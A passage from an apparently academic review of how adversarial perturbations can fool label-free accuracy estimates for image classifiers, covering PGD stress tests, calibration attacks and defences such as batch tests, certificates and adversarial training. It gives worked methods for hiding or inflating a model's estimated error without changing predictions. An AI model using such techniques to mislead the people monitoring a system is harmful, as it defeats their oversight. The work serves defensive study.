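The agreement estimate uses a second network, h′, trained independently on the same source distribution:

error ≈ share of target images on which h and h′ predict different classes

Unlike the critic behind the error bound, h′ is not trained to disagree. The estimate works only if the two networks tend to make different mistakes, because a mistake they share adds nothing to it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that agreement can rise under distribution shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong.

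Projection Norm, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, measures how far a network's weights move when it learns from the model's predictions on target images:

1. Use the model to assign a predicted class, or pseudo-label, to every target image.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained network from which the model was originally trained, and train it on the target images with these pseudo-labels. Call the resulting weights θ̃.
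3. Train another fresh copy on the same number of labelled source images, in the same way. Call its weights θ_ref.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of weights.

As a formula,

Projection Norm = ‖θ_ref − θ̃‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of squared differences. This is not a percentage, so the analyst needs some shifts with known errors to convert it into one.

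The method worked well on ordinary corruptions. Across corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the true error, compared with 94% for ATC. But it needs many images. In one set of runs on CIFAR-100, the share of variation it accounted for fell from 94% with 1,000 target images to 47% with 100.

Yu and colleagues also examined whether the methods err on the same datasets. They fitted a straight line to predict the true error from each method's score, then compared the residuals across methods. The residuals for average confidence, entropy and ATC had correlations above 0.9 with one another, so combining these three estimates would give little protection. The residuals for Projection Norm had correlations between −0.19 and 0.05 with those for the other methods.

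A later comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues was less favourable to Projection Norm. Its mean absolute error over 18 groups of natural and artificial shifts was 10.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 14.9 for an agreement estimate. On satellite images, Projection Norm was off by 22.2 points and ATC by 2.6. Someone who chose Projection Norm for its response to attacks could therefore get much less accurate error estimates on ordinary shifts than with ATC.

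### The Projection Norm stress test

Yu and colleagues perturbed every image in the CIFAR-10 test set with 20 steps of PGD, using budgets from 0.25 to 8. They do not state the units, but they took their attack from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which always gives ε on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 8 therefore means 8/255, and a budget of 4 matches the one in the attack on the error bound. An attacker could use the smallest budget, 0.25, only by feeding unrounded values directly to the network, because an ordinary image file stores whole pixel values and rounding would undo the changes.

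They converted each method's scores into error percentages by fitting a straight line for that method on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. They used 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Some estimates are negative because a straight line can go below zero. The table gives all figures in percent.

| Budget | True error | Average confidence | Entropy | ATC | Agreement | Projection Norm |
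|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −7.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 100 | −6.5 | −7.5 | −2.4 | not given | 25.0 |
| 8 | 100 | −6.5 | −7.5 | −2.4 | not given | 28.1 |

The confidence-based error estimates rose and then fell as the attack budget grew. At a budget of 0.25, average confidence gave an error estimate of 19.3%, which was too low but far enough above the 3.5% for unaltered images to give some warning. At budgets of 1 and above, its estimate was lower than for unaltered images, so an analyst would have concluded that the attacked data were easier than the original test set.

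Agreement's error estimate followed a similar course, peaking at 24.6% with a budget of 0.75. Small perturbations probably fooled only one of the two networks, while larger ones fooled both into choosing the same wrong class. Networks are more likely to make the same mistake when they start from the same pretrained weights, as these probably did. Agreement has no published estimates for budgets of 3 and above, but its published mean squared error covers all the budgets and implies that the missing estimates averaged about −5%.

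Projection Norm was the least accurate method at the smallest budget, with an estimate of 7.2% against a true error of 31.4%. At budgets of 0.75 and above, its estimate stayed between 24% and 32%, although the model misclassified nearly every image. An analyst would have seen the estimate rise to about five times its value on unaltered images, but would have had no reason to think the model had failed completely.

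The attack aimed only to make the model misclassify the images, and Yu and colleagues note that the perturbations were "not specifically optimized to evade detection". The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the estimates than an attack designed against them. For example, an average confidence close to 100% is suspicious, and an attacker who wanted the estimate to look normal could stop raising confidence once the average matched the source. Against Projection Norm, the attacker could add the movement of the weights to the loss, much as the attack on the error bound includes the critic. The estimates that failed this test would be unlikely to withstand a targeted attack, and Projection Norm's partial success is little evidence of how it would do against one.

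### Confident mistakes

The confidence estimates rise and fall because PGD keeps raising the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient pushes up the leading wrong class the most. Suppose that, partway through the attack, the model gives a dog photograph probabilities of 0.40 for dog, 0.45 for cat and 0.15 for fox, so it has just started to classify the photograph as a cat. The gradient pushes the dog logit down with strength 0.60 and pushes the other two up with strengths equal to their probabilities, 0.45 for cat and 0.15 for fox.

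If the attacker could change the logits directly by twice these amounts, the probability of cat would rise to 0.77, and a second such step would take it to 0.95. In practice the attacker has to change pixels, and the budget limits how far the logits can move. A small budget may run out soon after the image crosses the decision boundary, which leaves a mistake with low confidence, while a larger one leaves room to raise that confidence further.

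Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the effect on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, using ten steps of PGD on 500 images per run. They compared confidence on attacked and unaltered images using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unaltered image has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. The AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, where the model was more confident about the attacked image in almost 98% of pairs.

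Kalita and Singh tested ATC only on corrupted images, where its mean absolute error was 4.9 points, compared with 9.1 for average confidence. Their AUROC figures nevertheless limit what ATC could have reported on the attacked images. Suppose a network's error on unaltered images is 10%. ATC's threshold then leaves 90% of the unaltered images above it. If a share a of the attacked images is below the threshold, then in a share 0.9a of all pairs the unaltered image is above it and the attacked image is below it. These are all pairs in which the unaltered image has the higher confidence, so

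0.9a ≤ AUROC

At 8/255 this gives a ≤ 0.023/0.9, so ATC's error estimate a would have been at most 2.6%. At 4/255 the limit is 11.7%. Both limits are averages over the networks and would be slightly lower for networks with an error below 10%. In a related experiment on four of the same networks, plain PGD succeeded on 98% of images at 4/255 and on all of them at 8/255. The 2022 result for confidence estimates was therefore not specific to the networks that Yu and colleagues used.

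The stress test also supports the suspicion that the attack on the error bound was far from the strongest possible. At a budget of 4, PGD made Yu and colleagues' model misclassify every image. Marchant and colleagues' attack used the same budget on different networks and flipped only an estimated 58% of the correct predictions it targeted on CIFAR-10.1.

### Input directions that never occur in training

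Yu and colleagues also use a linear model to show how an estimate can miss errors when nobody is attacking. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input values, and the correct answer is also a weighted sum, with unknown weights θ\*. There are more input values than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Training picks the smallest of these, which gives no weight to any direction that is absent from the training inputs. The learned weights are

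θ̂ = Pθ\*

where P is the projection that keeps only the part of θ\* lying in directions that occur in training. For m target inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix X̃, the model's outputs and its average squared error are

outputs = X̃Pθ\*

squared error = ‖X̃(I − P)θ\*‖² / m

The error depends only on the part of θ\* that P removes. The outputs depend only on the part that P keeps, so no calculation based on the outputs alone can recover the removed part.

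Suppose the correct answer is the sum of two input values, and the second value is always zero in training. The model learns to return the first value. For the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3) it returns 1 each time, although the correct answers are 1, 2 and 4. Any estimate based on these outputs would be the same in all three cases.

The linear version of Projection Norm retrains the weights on the target inputs, using the model's own outputs as labels, and measures how far the weights move. Suppose the original weights are (1, 0), which give an output of 1 for the input (1, 3). Retraining finds the smallest weights that give the same output, (0.1, 0.3), which are 0.95 away from the original weights. The distance is 0.71 for the input (1, 1) and zero for (1, 0). It increases with the error, but it can never exceed the length of the original weights, which is 1 here, however large the error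 becomes.

Yu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 1,500 input values, of which the last 500 were zero in training and varied only in the target data. As this variation grew, the classification error and the linear Projection Norm both rose, while the average confidence did not change. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the squared error stays within fixed multiples of the squared distance. One assumption is that the correct weights have the same length when projected onto the source directions and onto the target directions. The two lengths were within a factor of two on most of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, but an attacker need not choose inputs that satisfy this assumption.

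The linear model does not explain the stress test by itself, because PGD changes inputs in the opposite way. In the linear example, changing the second input value changes the correct answer but not the output. PGD follows the gradient of the model's loss, so it finds changes that greatly alter the output while the correct label stays the same. The confidence estimates collapse because the model makes confident mistakes, not because its output stays the same.

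Both cases are possible because an estimate computed from outputs is the same for any two datasets with the same outputs. If an attacker gave the target images the same distribution of outputs as the source images, the estimates from difference of confidences and ATC would both equal the source error, whatever the true target error was. Projection Norm could still differ, because it retrains on the images themselves.

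### Estimates proposed since 2022

No later study appears to have repeated the stress test with newer estimates, or to have designed an attack that raises the true error while keeping ATC, agreement or Projection Norm low. *Aries* (2022), which estimates accuracy from the distance between inputs and the model's decision boundaries, acknowledges that an attacker could push inputs towards or away from those boundaries, and describes attacks as a concern for all such methods. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) instead uses adversarial perturbations as a tool within the estimator.

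Without experiments, the formulas of the newer methods still show where they could fail. Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores and found the nuclear norm the most reliable. It combines confidence with the variety of predicted classes. The analyst puts the model's probabilities into a matrix P with one row for each of n images and one column for each of K classes, and computes

score = ‖P‖\* / √(min(n, K) · n)

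where ‖P‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows vary in different directions. A high score suggests high accuracy. With 10 classes and complete confidence, the score is 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over the classes and 0.32 if they all fall in one class. An attack that pushed most images into the same wrong class would therefore lower the score and give a warning. But if the model confidently called every dog a cat, every cat a fox and so on around the classes, with equal numbers in each, the score would be 1 and the true error 100%.

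Methods that compare the model's outputs with the distribution of labels in the training data have the same weakness. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that average confidence overestimates performance because the mix of predicted classes changes, and corrects the estimate using the distance between the outputs and the training labels. Confident mistakes that preserve the mix would leave this distance close to zero.

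Unlike these methods, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, uses an outside model such as CLIP, which was trained on a large collection of images and captions. FRAP first rescales the outside model's probabilities to resemble those of the tested model. It then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence, and scores the image by how closely the tested model's probabilities match this average. As in ATC, a threshold set on source data turns the scores into an error estimate.

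An outside model can help if the perturbation does not fool it too. Suppose the tested model gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.99 for dog, and the outside model gives 0.70 for dog and 0.20 for cat. The score is 0.86. If an attack makes the tested model 99% confident in cat while the outside model's probabilities stay the same, the score falls to 0.66. Whether FRAP then counts the image as a mistake depends on the threshold. The tested model also has more weight in the average because it is more confident, so the more confident it is in a mistake, the more that mistake shifts the reference used to detect it.

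Li, Zhao and colleagues report tests on natural shifts and artificial corruptions. When they replaced the outside model's predictions with random ones, the mean absolute error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, which they interpret as robustness to a bad reference. However, an estimate that stays this accurate with a random reference must get much of its information from the tested model's own outputs, which an attacker can change.

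## Can the estimate be moved while the predictions stay the same?

An attacker can move a confidence-based error estimate by tens of percentage points without changing any predicted class. Researchers have published several attacks of this kind since 2021. They focused on users who rely on the confidence of individual predictions and did not test error estimates, but some reported average confidences, from which we can directly calculate the effect on the simplest estimate.

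### Calibration and the average

The usual measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are right:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

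The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighted by the number of examples in each bin. If the error estimate is one minus the average confidence, the estimate minus the true error is the same average without the absolute values. The ECE is therefore at least as large as the mistake in the estimate. It can be much larger, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another in the estimate but not in the ECE.

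Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 target images and has a confidence of 0.80 in every prediction.

| What the attacker does | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average | Estimated error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% | 0 |
| Raises every confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Lowers every confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.30 |
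| Lowers the right, raises the wrong | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.40 |

Raising the average confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the estimated error from 20% to 5%, although the true error stays at 20%. The attack in the last row produces the largest ECE, but the estimate still equals the true error.

Fixed predictions also limit how far the attacker can move the estimate. The estimated error cannot fall below zero, so it can be too low by at most the true error, which is 20 points here. With K classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the estimate can be too high by up to the accuracy minus 1/K, or 70 points with 10 classes. Raising confidence can therefore distort the estimate most when an ordinary shift has already made the model inaccurate, and lowering it can do so most when the model works well.

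### Reversing the ranking

The 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv works like the last row of the table. It computes the gradient of the confidence once and takes a single signed step:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ confidence), if the prediction is right

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ confidence), if the prediction is wrong

If the step changes the predicted class, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If the class still changes, the attacker leaves the image unaltered.

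Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their main measure is the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over every share of predictions that a user might choose to act on. With full access to a ResNet-50, they raised this average from 7.0% to 55.5% by changing each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 pixel levels. Accuracy stayed at 76.0%. On EfficientNet, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong after the attack. Changes a tenth as large still raised the ResNet-50 average to 26.9%, but rounding to whole pixel values would undo them.

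Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked networks without access to their weights, computing the gradients on ten other ResNet-50 networks instead. At a budget of 0.005, the average error for EfficientNet rose from 6.9% to 18.5%. The attack needs the correct labels, which another accurate model could supply. They also mention an attacker who would not need labels. Someone who wants a loan company to fail could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal, whether or not the decision is correct.

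### Pushing every confidence the same way

The attacks in *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) affect an error estimate more directly. The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of the model's predicted class. The underconfidence attack minimises the difference between pₖ and the probability of the runner-up class. Both reject any change that alters the predicted class.

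The main version uses no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that lower the objective. The budget was 0.05, or almost 13 pixel levels, about three times the budget in the attack on the error bound. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on 500 test images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-100, the object photographs of Caltech-101, and German traffic signs. Subtracting their published average confidences from one gives these error estimates:

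| Model and data | True error | Estimate before | After overconfidence attack | After underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 53.5% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 6.5% | 11.8% | 2.6% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 3.4% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 39.5% |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 11.9% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 40.9% |
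| ViT, traffic signs | 5.3% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 50.2% |

The underconfidence attack raised the estimate by 29 to 48 points, while the overconfidence attack lowered it by only 2 to 9. These models were accurate, so there was little error to hide. High confidence is also easier to lower than to raise. For ResNet-50 predictions on CIFAR-100 with a confidence near 0.90, lowering it by 10 points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by 10 took 36.5. This difference comes from softmax, because the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), need to fall only from 2.2 to 1.4 to lower confidence from 0.90 to 0.80, but must rise to 4.6 to reach 0.99.

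A version based on PGD was often weaker. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it moved the estimate to 25.3% or 4.9%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the weakness to the requirement that predictions stay the same, because the gradient steps that change confidence most also tend to change the prediction. When lowering confidence, they had to discard most of each step. The attack also ran for only ten steps, so a more careful gradient attack might do better.

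They also tested Galil and El-Yaniv's rule of lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones. On the same model and data, the ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.606, and the average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.502, which would have raised the estimated error to 49.8%. The increases did not offset the decreases because the model was right on about 88% of the images. An attacker who added 0.40 to the confidence of every wrong answer could subtract only about 0.05 from that of every right answer if the average were to stay the same.

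Later work found a weakness in the underconfidence objective. It stops improving once the top two classes are level, even if each has a probability of almost one half. *The Confidence Trap* replaces it with the distance from a uniform distribution:

sum over classes of pⱼ · ln(K · pⱼ)

This is zero only when every class has probability 1/K. The new attack also searches more widely for links to add or remove. On Cora, a citation graph of research papers, the older attack raised the ECE of one calibrated network only from about 0.045 to 0.048, while the new one raised it to 0.089.

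*The Confidence Trap* also concludes that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. Under the usual definition of ECE, this is true only for underconfidence attacks. If every confidence is 1, the ECE equals the true error, so it shrinks as accuracy rises. With seven classes and 80% accuracy, the ECE would be 0.20, but the paper's formula gives 0.71. The paper's measured values after overconfidence attacks were all below 0.09.

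The idea has since spread beyond image classifiers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the confidence that language models state in words and finds that GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose in most cases.

### Attacks that need no labels

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks that push every confidence in one direction without using labels. The most effective, the stabilising attack, uses PGD to minimise −ln pₖ, where k is the class the model already predicts. The attack doesn't explicitly constrain the predicted label, but raising pₖ reinforces it, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall.

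The researchers attacked methods that measure uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and 150 steps. These methods included Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network on each pass, and deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks. In one test, the researchers mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images and altered only the unfamiliar ones. At the larger budgets, the models became more certain about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones.

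Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted attack better than a single network, and that larger ensembles resisted better still. In a later study, ensembles of five networks were the least robust of the methods tested. The results are compatible because the earlier study compared ensembles with a single network, while the later one compared them mainly with dropout. Neither result shows that an ensemble reliably protects an estimate.

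The 2023 study tested only overconfidence. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) added an underconfidence attack that pushes the probabilities towards 1/K, again without labels. They ran both attacks on 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. All 23 networks had undergone adversarial training, which should make their uncertainty estimates harder to move than those of ordinary networks.

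Ledda and colleagues report a signed version of the ECE, which is positive when a model is underconfident. (The printed formula has its two terms in the opposite order, but the reported values follow this convention.) Apart from rounding within bins, it equals accuracy minus average confidence, which is also the estimated error minus the true error when the error is estimated from average confidence. The overconfidence attack lowered the estimated error by 9 to 27 points on the eight ImageNet networks and by 7 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, excluding one network on which they consider gradient attacks unreliable.

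The estimate dropped most on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a true error of about 44%. The attack moved the estimate from 1 point too low to 28 points too low, so an analyst would have seen an error of about 16%. Attacks on accurate models could hide much less error.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small perturbations caused large shifts in the output of a small Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. A guarantee that the predicted class will not change does not protect against these attacks. *CalCErt* (2026) notes that most existing certificates cover only the predicted class, not the confidence.

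### Which estimates would move

No published experiment appears to test these attacks on the other error estimates, but the effects can be derived from the estimates' formulas. Difference of confidences subtracts the average target confidence from a quantity fixed by the source data, so an attack shifts it by the same number of points as the simple average.

The error estimate from average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, changes only when an image's score crosses the threshold. In the earlier example with five target images, the threshold is 0.70 and the true error is 40%.

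| What the attacker does | Confidences | One minus average | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96, 0.88, 0.75, 0.62, 0.50 | 25.8% | 40% |
| Raises the three highest | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.62, 0.50 | 18.2% | 40% |
| Raises the fourth past the threshold | 0.96, 0.88, 0.75, 0.71, 0.50 | 24.0% | 20% |
| Raises the two lowest past the threshold | 0.96, 0.88, 0.75, 0.71, 0.71 | 19.8% | 0% |

An attack that raises confidence in general can leave the ATC estimate unchanged if it affects only images already above the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can instead target the images just below it and eliminate the estimated error with small changes in confidence.

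A strong overconfidence attack would defeat ATC even without this knowledge. After the attack on the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, average confidence was 0.004 short of 1. With a threshold of 0.90, each image below the threshold is at least 0.10 short of 1, so at most about 4% of the images could have been below it. ATC's error estimate is the share of images below the threshold, so it would have been at most about 4%, while the true error was 11.9%.

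The nuclear norm score that Deng and colleagues preferred would also rise. In the simplest case, the model predicts every class equally often, has the same confidence c in every prediction, and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. The score then equals c, so raising confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score by the same amount.

The agreement estimate uses only predicted classes, so it cannot change if the perturbations leave both networks' predictions unchanged, even if the confidences change. But the attacks above preserve only the predictions of the network under attack. Suppose the two networks disagree on 20 of 100 images. An attacker who knows both networks could alter those 20 images so that the second network's predictions match those of the network under attack. The estimated error would fall from 20% to zero, while the predictions of the network under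 attack stayed the same.

Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound also counts disagreements, but its critic takes the model's logits or features as input, and these can change without changing the predicted class. Raising the model's confidence may give target images the same logits as confident source images, on which the critic was trained to agree with the model. In the running example, reducing the critic's discrepancy from 25 points to zero would lower the bound from 38.4% to 13.4%, below the true target error of 25%. The attacker would have violated the bound without causing any new errors or knowing any labels. Marchant and colleagues did not test this attack.

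### Making a sound model look unreliable

Ledda and colleagues (2023) treat overconfidence attacks as a threat to a system's integrity and underconfidence attacks as a threat to its availability, because operators may disregard a model that always seems unsure. Their 2024 paper describes a hospital that orders further tests whenever a model is uncertain. An attacker who raised the uncertainty for every patient could overload the hospital with unnecessary tests. *The Confidence Trap* describes a fraudster who adds transactions to lower a fraud score from 99% to 60%, so the case goes to a slow manual review instead of triggering an automatic response.

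These examples concern individual decisions, but the same attack on an error estimate could lead an operator to withdraw the whole model. The ResNet-50 for traffic signs had a true error of 2.8%, and altering every image would have raised its estimated error from 2.0% to 40.9%. If its operator withdrew any model with an estimated error above 10%, altering about a fifth of the images, chosen at random, would be enough to have it withdrawn.

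The error bound may be vulnerable to the same manipulation. An underconfidence attack produces near-ties between classes, which are rare on source images, so a critic could disagree with the model on them while losing little agreement on source images. Suppose the attacker in the running example altered half of the target images at random and the critic learned to disagree on all of those. It would then disagree on 64% of the target instead of 28%, and the bound would rise from 38.4% to 74.4%. The true error would still be 25%, so the bound would hold but would be too loose to be of much use.

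An attacker might want this outcome so that staff bring back an older, weaker model or ignore later warnings. A small labelled sample would expose the false alarm. Among 200 traffic signs, the operator would find about 6 mistakes instead of the 82 the estimate implied.

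## Can the manipulation be detected, or its effect limited?

A defender who cannot label all the target data has four main options: test the data for a harmful shift, prove a limit on the damage perturbations can do, train the model to resist perturbations, or refuse to vouch for the model when the data look too unfamiliar. None of these guarantees that the error estimate is close to the true target error. Labelling a small random sample of the target data comes much closer to guaranteeing this.

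### Testing a whole batch

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, proposed a test called Detectron. It examines a batch of unlabelled target inputs and raises an alarm if the shift might make the model less accurate. Models tolerate many shifts, so an alarm for every change in the inputs would be of little use. Detectron therefore looks for classifiers that do as well as the deployed model on source data but contradict it on the batch:

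1. Train a new classifier of the same kind as the model on the labelled source data, with a small reward for disagreeing with the model on the target batch.
2. Train further classifiers in the same way, each rewarded only for the target inputs on which all the earlier ones agreed with the model.
3. Record the share of target inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees with the model.
4. Repeat the procedure with held-out source inputs in place of the target batch, and raise an alarm if the target share is significantly higher.

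For a batch of m inputs, the reward for each disagreement is 1/(m + 1) of the reward for one correct source prediction. With 10 inputs, disagreeing on all of them adds only 10/11 of the reward for one correct source prediction, so getting a source prediction wrong in order to disagree more always lowers the total. The critic used for the error bound, by contrast, gives the source and target rates equal weight.

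Ginsberg and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler test, in which a classifier's disagreement is measured on n new inputs from each distribution. If there is no shift, the probability that it disagrees more often on the target inputs is at most

½ · (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 41%, and a higher probability implies a shift. The practical test departs from the theorem by counting disagreements on the same target inputs that it trains on, because splitting a batch of 10 would leave too few.

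Marchant and colleagues used heart-disease records with five levels of severity to test whether their complement loss improves Detectron. They repeated each experiment 500 times and measured the AUROC, which here is the probability that a shifted batch gets a higher score than an unshifted one.

| Target records | Even-spread loss | Complement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
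| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The improvement is clear for small batches, but nobody had attacked these records, so the results do not show how well Detectron would detect tampering. With small batches, Detectron would also miss some attacks by chance. If an attacker alters 12.5% of the inputs, about 26% of random batches of 10 contain no altered input.

An attacker who keeps a critic in agreement with the model also suppresses the kind of signal Detectron measures. Detectron may still be harder to fool than the error bound, because it trains whole new classifiers that can pick up traces of the manipulation in the pixels, whereas a logit critic only has the model's outputs. However, attackers have defeated batch detectors before when they knew how the detectors worked. An alarm also doesn't show how large the error is, and the absence of an alarm does not prove that the error estimate is right.

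### Proving a limit on the damage

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. It measures a shift by its Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. For an attack, this distance is at most the average size of the perturbations, counting unaltered images as zero.

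The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every image before the model classifies it. If two images are close together, their noisy versions overlap so much that the model must often treat them alike. For an average change of d, this gives

accuracy after the attack ≥ accuracy before the attack − erf( d / (2√2 · σ) )

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. Both accuracies are those of the model with added noise.

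Kumar and colleagues measure changes to images by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), while the attack on the error bound has a budget for each pixel value. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 change of √3,072 × 4/255 = 0.87. If the attacker alters a share f of the images, the average change is at most 0.87f. The theorem then gives these limits on the loss of accuracy, in percentage points:

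| Attack fraction | Average change | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.11 | 17.2 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 33.6 | 17.2 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 61.5 | 33.6 | 17.2 |

The theorem gives a limit for every average change, so there is no single certified radius. Kumar and colleagues also attacked their noisy CIFAR-10 models directly, with ℓ2 changes of up to 2 per image, so 0.87 is well within the range they studied.

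Altering a quarter of the images can never lower accuracy by more than 25 points, so the limits for σ = 0.25 are useless to someone who knows what fraction was attacked. When that fraction, f, is known, an earlier step in the proof gives a better limit of f · erf(0.87 / (2√2 · σ)). With half the images altered, this limit is 46 points for σ = 0.25, 31 for σ = 0.5 and 17 for σ = 1. More noise strengthens the guarantee but usually makes the model less accurate even without an attack. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with σ = 0.5 hides much of the picture.

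The guarantee almost disappears for larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows an ℓ2 change of 6.1. Even with σ = 1, the improved limit for an attack on half the images is 49.9 points, compared with 50 without any certificate.

The theorem also covers any score between 0 and 1 that a fixed rule computes from a noisy image and its label. The noisy model's average confidence can therefore change by no more than the limit for its accuracy, and the gap between a confidence-based error estimate and the true error can change by at most twice that limit. The theorem does not cover the error bound, because the bound's critic trains on the altered images and so is not a fixed rule.

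The theorem limits how much an attack can change the true error from its value on the unaltered target data, but an analyst without target labels does not know that value. If it were 25% and the limit were 17.2 points, the error under attack could be at most 42.2%. Starting from the error on the labelled source data instead would not help much, because photographs from different cameras usually differ by far more than an attacker's perturbation.

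### Certifying the confidence

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) combines two guarantees for each image. As long as the altered image is within a chosen ℓ2 distance of the original, the predicted class cannot change and the confidence must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Both guarantees come from averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the image.

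From these limits they calculate the worst possible Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right prediction or 0 for a wrong one. The worst case gives every right prediction its lowest confidence and every wrong one its highest:

worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for right predictions and u² for wrong ones

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly with a confidence of 0.80 on every image, and certified limits keep that confidence between 0.70 and 0.90 under attack. The Brier score is 0.160 without an attack and at most 0.234 with one. An error estimate based on average confidence would stay between 10% and 30%, compared with a true error of 20%. Unlike the Brier score, this range can be calculated without labels.

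The expected calibration error is harder to certify because an attacker can move predictions from one confidence bin to another. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the arrangement that gives the largest error. If the search misses it, the computed error is lower than the true worst case, so they call the result an approximate certificate.

These limits also help an analyst who receives only the altered images. If an altered image's certified distance is at least as large as the perturbation, the original image lies within that distance and must have had the same predicted class. The attacker can therefore have changed predictions only on images without a sufficient certificate, which the analyst can count. This count limits how much the attack can have raised the true error, but it does not give the error on the original images.

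### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training perturbs each training image to raise the model's loss, then trains the model to classify the perturbed image correctly. It does not guarantee robustness, but it makes models much harder to attack. The most robust ImageNet model that Ledda and colleagues examined had an error of 21.1% on unaltered images. The strongest known attacks with a budget of 4/255 raised it to 40.4%. The same attacks would make an undefended model misclassify nearly every image. If the attacker altered a random half of the images, the robust model's error would be about 31%.

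Emde and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects attacks that change a model's confidence but not its predictions. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points, and the last column gives the error under the most harmful of four attacks. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Data and training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.06 | 18.79 |
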